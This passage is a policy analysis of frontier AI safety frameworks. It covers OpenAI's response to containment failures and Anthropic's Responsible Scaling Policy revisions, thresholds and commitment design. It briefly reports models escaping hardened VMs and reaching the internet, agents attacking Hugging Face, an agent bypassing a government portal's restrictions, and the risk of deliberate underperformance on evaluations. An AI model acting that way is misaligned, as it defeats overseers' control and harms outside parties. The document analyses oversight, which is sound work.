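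The second pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI abandoned the affected run and planned a fresh one. It also had its strongest models attack its new offline training environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports results including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between supposedly isolated tasks. It is better that OpenAI found these weaknesses itself than learned of them from a victim, but their variety suggests that others may remain.

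On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, not counting the time taken to notice the problem. In the September episode, the alert took 15 minutes and acknowledgement took another three, so an immediate order under the new system would have ended it in about 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours. Almost all of that time is detection, so a faster alert would now help much more than a faster stop.

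OpenAI changed its practices before it revised its framework. In August it announced that it would revise the framework to bring the new safeguards together. By November it also required safety cases, and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. Acting first was quicker than waiting for a new document, but outsiders had to piece together the current rules from several announcements.

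They also depended heavily on OpenAI for the facts. The security company CrowdStrike checked key findings about the July incident, and METR and Redwood Research assessed the models' behaviour. The timings for September come from OpenAI's incident report.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research, November 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. The first is that models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second requires Anthropic to "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". Anthropic must compare that rate with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly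 be a substantial cause, and the trend, if it continued, must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9²).

Anthropic had some warning. In February 2026, it acknowledged that an earlier version of this threshold was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out. Its August report put the speed-up below two, and METR's estimate of about two followed on 5 November. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than what it had observed from current models. The statement appears in the filings for its planned share sale, most recently *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1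 Registration Statement* (2026). The words "or expect" in the definition allowed Anthropic to declare the threshold met before it had observed the doubling.

The policy gives the final decision on risk to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those of other developers.

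Meeting the threshold did not require a pause. The firmest consequence is that Anthropic must show independent reviewers the full risk report for a model that has crossed the threshold if the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Anthropic asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days and can withhold material from them only for legal reasons. The company also plans to record and analyse all critical work on AI development and to pursue ambitious research on security.

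Anthropic's policy presents its strongest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and the company does not promise to meet that standard alone. Under these recommendations, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that neither state-backed attackers nor its own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe.

It does promise to delay development until it has strong safeguards in two situations: when it clearly leads all competitors, or when all competitors with similar models already have such safeguards. Neither seemed to apply in November. OpenAI's best model had scored slightly above Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index in September, and OpenAI had just paused training because of a containment failure.

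Anthropic had already said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's first filing that it would not slow down alone and that self-improving AI was its core business plan. If that reading is right, the announcement was both a safety warning and good news for investors, which makes the company's motives harder to judge.

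Under the policy, the duty to seek outside review depends on whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic based its announcement on future models and its overall pace, so it is unclear which existing model, if any, the duty covers. Outsiders also could not check the forecast, because the models did not yet exist and Anthropic had redacted much of METR's evidence.

### Notice, readiness and judgement

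| Case | Notice before the ability arrived | Was the response ready? | What decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Seven months of published planning | Yes, under a narrowed security standard | Written rule, with doubt counting as a reason to act |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No written trigger | No, so Anthropic restricted access | Fresh judgement |
| Astra, August 2026 | Six months after OpenAI's first High rating | Partly, with 25 days of further work | Written rule, then judgement about whether safeguards were sufficient |
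| Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Nine months of growing doubt | Unclear, as much of the plan was still work in progress | Written rule, applied to a forecast |

In the first three cases, the company warned about a model it had already built. A trigger set one lead time below the threshold would have fired earlier. The delay did less harm than it might have, because a developer can hold a model back until safeguards are ready.

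Holding back a release does not prevent dangers that arise inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking an internal test, and automated research speeds up progress whether or not customers can use the models. Safeguards have to be ready before a model gains the dangerous ability, and OpenAI's were not ready in either July or September.

The two rules that required only doubt led to action before the evidence was complete. But the tightest restrictions on release, those for Mythos Preview, came from a judgement made at the time rather than from a rule. That reflects well on the people who made the decision, but it gives little assurance that other leaders, or the same ones under more commercial pressure, would do the same. A written rule at least lets outsiders notice when a company fails to act.

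The companies chose to announce all four of these cases, so the cases are not a fair sample. In a hypothetical example, developers have 20 alarms and handle 10 of them well. If they disclose eight of those 10 and two of the others, 80% of the public cases will be ones they handled well.

Incidents that affect outsiders are harder to conceal, but they can still be disclosed late. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for health statistics in June 2026, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. All four threshold cases come from two companies. Other developers that have announced nothing may have models that reached no threshold, but they may also have tested them poorly or withheld the results.

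## Should commitments be fixed or adjustable?

Anthropic and OpenAI write their own safety rules, and both have changed them. A commitment may not restrain a developer that can change it at will, but making it impossible to change may force people to do something useless or harmful. This problem is most serious for if-then commitments, which tie safeguards to a model's capabilities, because a developer is supposed to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready.

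### The best case for each

A fixed commitment settles a hard decision before anyone knows which product or rival will be at stake. By the time a model is finished, the people deciding whether to hold it back have spent years and a lot of money on it, and they can usually find a reason to release it. Other people can also plan around a fixed commitment. If a developer has promised to keep a model private until hospitals have repaired their software, the hospitals know how long they have. Outsiders can also check a fixed commitment much more easily than a promise to act responsibly, because the safeguards were either in place on the day of release or they were not.

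The argument for adjustable commitments is that people writing rules have to guess what will matter later. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. When it rewrote the policy two and a half years later, it pointed out that models could now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own.

Even a sensible rule can turn out badly. Anthropic had promised to test its models every three months but found that the deadline made staff test often rather than well. In October 2024, it admitted that it had finished one round three days late because staff were improving their methods. It also admitted that some tests had not been designed to show the sixfold safety margin mentioned in its policy, because nobody knew how to predict such a margin with confidence. If the rule had been unchangeable, staff would have had to keep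 meeting a deadline that made the tests worse. Anthropic instead changed the rule to require testing every six months, or after a fourfold rise in effective compute if that came first. The drawback is that a model can improve a lot in six months.

### Time inconsistency

In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government that always does what seems best at the time can end up worse off than one that follows a fixed rule. In one of their examples, a government announces that it will not pay for flood defences on a flood plain where nobody ought to build. People build there anyway because they expect the government to protect houses once they exist, and it then pays for the defences. Nothing unexpected has happened, but once the houses are built, the government no longer has any reason to do what it announced. Economists call this time inconsistency.

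A developer's pledge can fail in the same way. Suppose a firm has promised to pause if its model crosses a threshold, and the model crosses it. In invented units, the firm would lose 10 by pausing alone, from missed sales and falling behind rivals, but only 4 by breaking the pledge, from reduced trust. It therefore breaks the pledge. If rivals also pause, the firm falls less far behind and would lose only 3 by pausing, so it keeps the pledge.

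The firm may have been sincere at the start. Suppose a believable pledge is worth 12 to it because the pledge attracts staff and customers. Making and keeping the pledge would leave the firm 2 ahead. But by the time the model crosses the threshold, the firm already has the 12 and compares only the 10 it would lose by keeping the pledge with the 4 it would lose by breaking it. Outsiders who foresee this will not believe the pledge, so the firm never gets the 12. It would do better if it could bind itself in advance to keep the pledge.

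A law could raise the cost of breaking the pledge from 4 to above 10 by adding a fine of more than 6. The other solution is to reduce the cost of pausing by getting rivals to join in. If the firm thinks there is a probability q that they will, it expects pausing to cost 10 − 7q. That is less than the cost of breaking the pledge without a fine only if q is above about 86%.

Committing the firm to an automatic pause is worthwhile only if the alarm is right often enough. Suppose a pause prevents 30 of damage to other people when the danger is real, and none when it isn't. Since the pause costs 10 either way, the alarm has to be right more than a third of the time. In the earlier example of false alarms, one indicator was right 32% of the times it fired, and two independent indicators were right 81% of the times they fired together. An automatic pause triggered by one indicator would therefore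 lose slightly on average, while one that required both would gain about 14 per alarm but miss more of the real dangers.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first published framework of this kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy paired levels of capability with sets of safeguards. If the safeguards were not ready, the company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

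Anthropic hoped that the policy would push its staff to build safeguards and encourage other companies to adopt similar policies. It also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would lead governments and rivals to act, and that governments would then help with safeguards that one company could not manage alone. Anthropic therefore made its most ambitious promises on the assumption that governments and other companies would also be acting by the time it had to keep them.

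The first version of Anthropic's commitments let it loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version widened this exception considerably. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were therefore conditional in principle.

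The table draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and its last column is a judgement about each change.

| Version | Date | Main changes | Effect on Anthropic's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Longer test interval; a threshold for AI that can copy itself became a prompt for more tests; new threshold for AI research | Mixed |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for weapons work by states; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
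| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrower security standard | Looser |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the implied pause; added Risk Reports and a Roadmap | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; stated that Anthropic remains free to pause | Little change |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
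| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrower threshold for AI research; fewer staff see full reports; Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Mixed |

Anthropic gave a reason for nearly every change, and many of the reasons are good, but the timing is more troubling. In March 2025, seven weeks before it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below. The promise would have come due at about the time the company reached ASL-3. Anthropic explained that capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, which is true, but the change also meant that nobody had written down what would trigger the next round of precautions.

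### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that wording in Version 3.0 in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their influence.

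The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons. Under the old policy, it had also promised to protect more capable models from theft by most state-backed attackers, but it now only recommends this for the industry.

Anthropic added two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals that the company does not regard as binding but will grade itself on. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why the company believes the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because rivals have similar ones, the report must also describe what the company did to alert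 the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic also changed its default. As Williams and Freund explain, it used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two arrangements might produce much the same result if everyone knew exactly what rivals were doing. But Anthropic expects that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell, and the weaker safeguards would then stay in place by default.

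Under its old policy, Anthropic had to make a full case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals if that model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, though it was already finding the threshold hard to rule out. Version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold two weeks later, just as it was becoming relevant. However, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which addressed some of the same issues.

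### Karnofsky's reasons

Holden Karnofsky helped devise policies of this kind in 2023, before joining Anthropic, and later led the rewrite. He mainly argues that people seldom know enough about the future to choose a binding commitment well. A bad one wastes effort, encourages staff to satisfy its wording instead of its purpose, and turns people against safety rules in general.

He thinks the old policy worked when its targets were difficult but achievable. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate to block questions about biological weapons, and a published requirement helped persuade them. But Anthropic could not stop the best state-backed thieves in the time available unless it halted development, perhaps for years. RAND had described its highest security standard as "currently not possible". Staff could therefore try approaches that were unlikely to succeed, or make small improvements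 and hope that the deadline did not come soon.

Karnofsky also thought that the policy distorted the company's view of risk. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to pause alone, so it was under strong pressure to find that the model had not. He does not believe Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

Karnofsky's last concern is that a company may spend a long time unable to show whether a risk is low or high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it cannot argue strongly that they are safe. But these tests do not prove that the models are dangerous, and by the time a long laboratory trial ends, more powerful models are available. Karnofsky expects that if one company paused alone on such evidence, the pause would look like a false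 alarm and persuade few governments.

Later events give some support to the argument about distortion. Anthropic's November declaration on accelerated research did not oblige it to pause, and the company might have been slower to make the declaration if it had. But critics can cite the same episode, because a declaration that carries no obligation may not change what the company does.

### Was it a broken promise?

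Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep its commitment, but says it still broke a promise that people had relied on. When a critic complained that the original policy did not say when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

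Anthropic's defenders answer that every version allowed for revision and contained an escape clause. Hubinger says the policy was meant to state where the lines were, not to guarantee that they would never move. The policy's text mostly supports Anthropic, but its staff's descriptions of it support the critics. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

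People disagree less about whether Anthropic should have kept the old rule. Habryka calls it unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants the company held to account for having made the promise. In the invented example, this is a dispute about the 4, the penalty for breaking a pledge. If outsiders forgive a broken pledge because the reasons were good, companies will lose less by breaking the next one, but if outsiders punish every revision, companies will promise less or keep bad rules. Mowshowitz now treats Anthropic's new commitments as statements of intent.

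Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought the lost commitment was worth less than it seemed. In their view, the company could have paused as promised and fallen behind, or left the promise in place and used the escape clause when the time came. Relying on the clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that it was adding little to the danger even if it was adding a lot. They preferred that Anthropic change the commitment openly and disclose more in return.

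Williams and Freund still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that broke a promise to pause would attract far more attention than one that published a report admitting the danger. Other developers might also copy the weaker promises without the extra disclosure. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum budget or staff for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Neither promise would have required Anthropic to stop while rivals continued, so its argument about acting alone does not explain why it left them out.

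### The record since February

Anthropic has met some of its non-binding goals early. It started its planned research into unconventional security methods by April. On 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule, it completed an automated system for finding ways round its biological safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes how the company compared the system with outside researchers who competed for rewards between April and September. These results fit Karnofsky's view that people work harder towards a target they can reach. But Anthropic chose goals it thought achievable and assessed its own progress, which made a good completion rate more likely.

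The July amendment shows how a technical clarification can remove a duty. Under version 3.4, the threshold for AI research is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, not steady progress. The amendment makes sense for this purpose, but it also means that AI could take over most of the company's research without meeting the threshold's second test, as long as ideas became harder to find at the same rate.

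Version 3.4 was still in force on 2 December, according to Anthropic. More changes may be coming, since the company's October Roadmap included plans for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

Anthropic has also shown that it will sometimes wait. On 30 November it delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news. A short delay may therefore cost a leading company much less than opponents of acting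 alone assume, although investors may also have taken it as a sign of an unusually powerful model. Delaying a release does not necessarily stop training or internal use, so this case is weak evidence about the cost of a long pause in development. Mowshowitz had promised to admit to being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost, and a six-week delay with a rising share price does not meet that condition.

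### Should a trigger force a response?

Governments face a similar choice about what to do when an indicator reaches its trigger. Sarma and colleagues at RAND want triggers to be concrete and observable, but to start a review of the plan rather than a fixed response.

How dangerous a capability is depends on the circumstances. A model that finds software flaws is a serious threat if attackers benefit more than defenders, but may be welcome if defenders get it first. Different policies also require different evidence. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what models can do, but would adjust support for workers in response to observed changes in the job market. A single score used to trigger both policies would be the wrong measure for at least one of them.

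Automatic responses also give companies a reason to manipulate the measurement. Sarma and colleagues report that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public leaderboard, substantially different from the model it released. Meta wanted a high score, but a developer would want a low one if a high score triggered an expensive pause. Deliberate underperformance is also harder to detect than an inflated score.

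Supporters of fixed commitments reply that discretion fails when pressure is greatest. A capability jump is likely to come at a time of fierce competition and excited investors, and a review lets everyone involved argue that this model is an exception. They worry about adjustments like Anthropic's change to its security standard eight days before a release. But the evidence is mixed, because Anthropic also withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public when no written rule required it to.

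A government could combine the two approaches by setting a deadline and a default. When the indicator reached its trigger, the named official would have, say, 14 days to publish a decision with reasons. If the official published nothing in that time, the planned response would start automatically. The official could still reject a bad reading, but could not avoid the decision by waiting. The reasons given might be poor, so someone outside the agency would need to be able to challenge them.

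### Fixed procedures with adjustable numbers

The European Union's AI Act fixes the procedure but leaves its main number, a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, adjustable. The Act took more than three years to pass and will be difficult to amend, according to CFG's *The closing window for AI governance*. But the European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a quicker kind of law. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

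If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it falls by 23% in three months, 41% in six, and about 23-fold in three years. The delegated act can therefore keep the threshold from becoming badly outdated, which a full amendment could not. The Commission could still raise the threshold under pressure from industry, but it cannot use the delegated act to rewrite the main duties that apply above the threshold.

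### Changes that may only tighten

If companies could only make their commitments stricter, they could not weaken them shortly before a release. Anthropic already applies a version of this rule to its existing ASL-3 safeguards. It may change the details, but it has promised to keep protection at least as strong.

Such a rule also preserves mistakes. Under it, Anthropic would still be testing every three months, and would still have to apply its ASL-3 safeguards to any model that reached its original threshold for self-copying, which it later judged too low to justify them. People can also disagree about whether a change makes a commitment stricter, for example when a company proposes fewer but better tests. A company that knows it can never loosen its commitments will also promise less. The rule is therefore better suited to safeguards that already work than to promises about models that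 haven't been built yet.

### Outside approval

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can insist on an outside review of a Risk Report, but the policy gives it no veto over the rules. About once a year, a separate reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the outcomes were good.

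An approver with a real veto could stop managers from rewriting a rule for their own convenience. The approver would need enough technical knowledge to recognise a weak argument, and should not depend on the company for money or future access. Even then, it could approve a bad change if the company controlled the evidence it saw.

### Notice periods

Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. California's SB 53 allows even later publication. A large developer must review its framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The public may therefore learn about the change only after the company has begun to follow it.

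SB 53 does make a framework enforceable while it is in effect, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it fails to follow its own published rules. But a fine for breaking a pledge has little effect on a firm that can amend the pledge first, and $1 million is small compared with the cost of delaying a major model. Anthropic also meets such legal requirements through a separate compliance document, so the fines probably do not apply to the promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

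A longer notice period for weakening rules would be more useful, and stricter rules could still take effect at once. If Anthropic had had to give 90 days' notice of its change on 14 May 2025, the narrower security standard would have taken effect on 12 August, 82 days after it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard or delay the release. A notice period prevents last-minute weakening and gives critics time to object, but a company that is willing to wait can still weaken any rule. A notice period can also keep a harmful rule in force for three months during a crisis. An emergency exception would prevent that, but companies may abuse it.

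### Expiry dates

A company could promise not to change a rule for 12 months, after which the rule would lapse unless the company renewed it. The company might accept a stricter rule because a mistake would bind it only for a limited time. People who relied on the promise would know how long it lasted. At METR's 131-day doubling time, AI time horizons grow about sevenfold in a year, so a much longer term would risk keeping an obsolete threshold in force.

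A rule with an expiry date can lapse with nothing to replace it. A company under pressure can let the rule expire without having to break it, and a divided legislature can let a law expire because it cannot agree on a replacement. The old rule could instead stay in force until somebody approved a new one. That would protect against neglect but bring back some of the risk of keeping an outdated rule.

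### Pledges conditional on rivals

A conditional pledge directly addresses time inconsistency, because the firm promises to pause only when the loss from pausing is small enough for it to keep its word. Anthropic's pledge to delay development if all its closest competitors have strong safeguards is one example. The company has also promised to make a significant effort to copy any single safeguard that works much better than its own and costs no more to put in place, though it would not necessarily delay a model to do so.

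The weakness of a conditional pledge is that it depends on all rivals pausing. In the invented example, a firm keeps its pledge only if it is at least 86% sure that its rivals will pause. It keeps the pledge if it has one rival that is 90% likely to pause. If it has two such rivals acting independently, the chance that both pause is only 81%, so it abandons the pledge. A single developer that is reckless, or whose plans nobody can verify, can release all the others from their pledges.

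OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to lower its own requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions stop a company from secretly using a competitor as an excuse to weaken its safeguards, or from dropping to the competitor's level. But if the rival has almost no safeguards, staying slightly above it may offer very little protection, and OpenAI itself judges whether the change would increase the risk.

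Governments could make pledges more dependable by imposing the same duty on every developer at once. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, but calls for laws that would limit the speed of AI development and prevent full recursive self-improvement. A national law would lower a firm's cost of pausing towards 3 if its main rivals were in the same country. If a strong competitor abroad kept going, the cost would stay closer to 10, and the firm would have good reason to lobby for the law's repeal.
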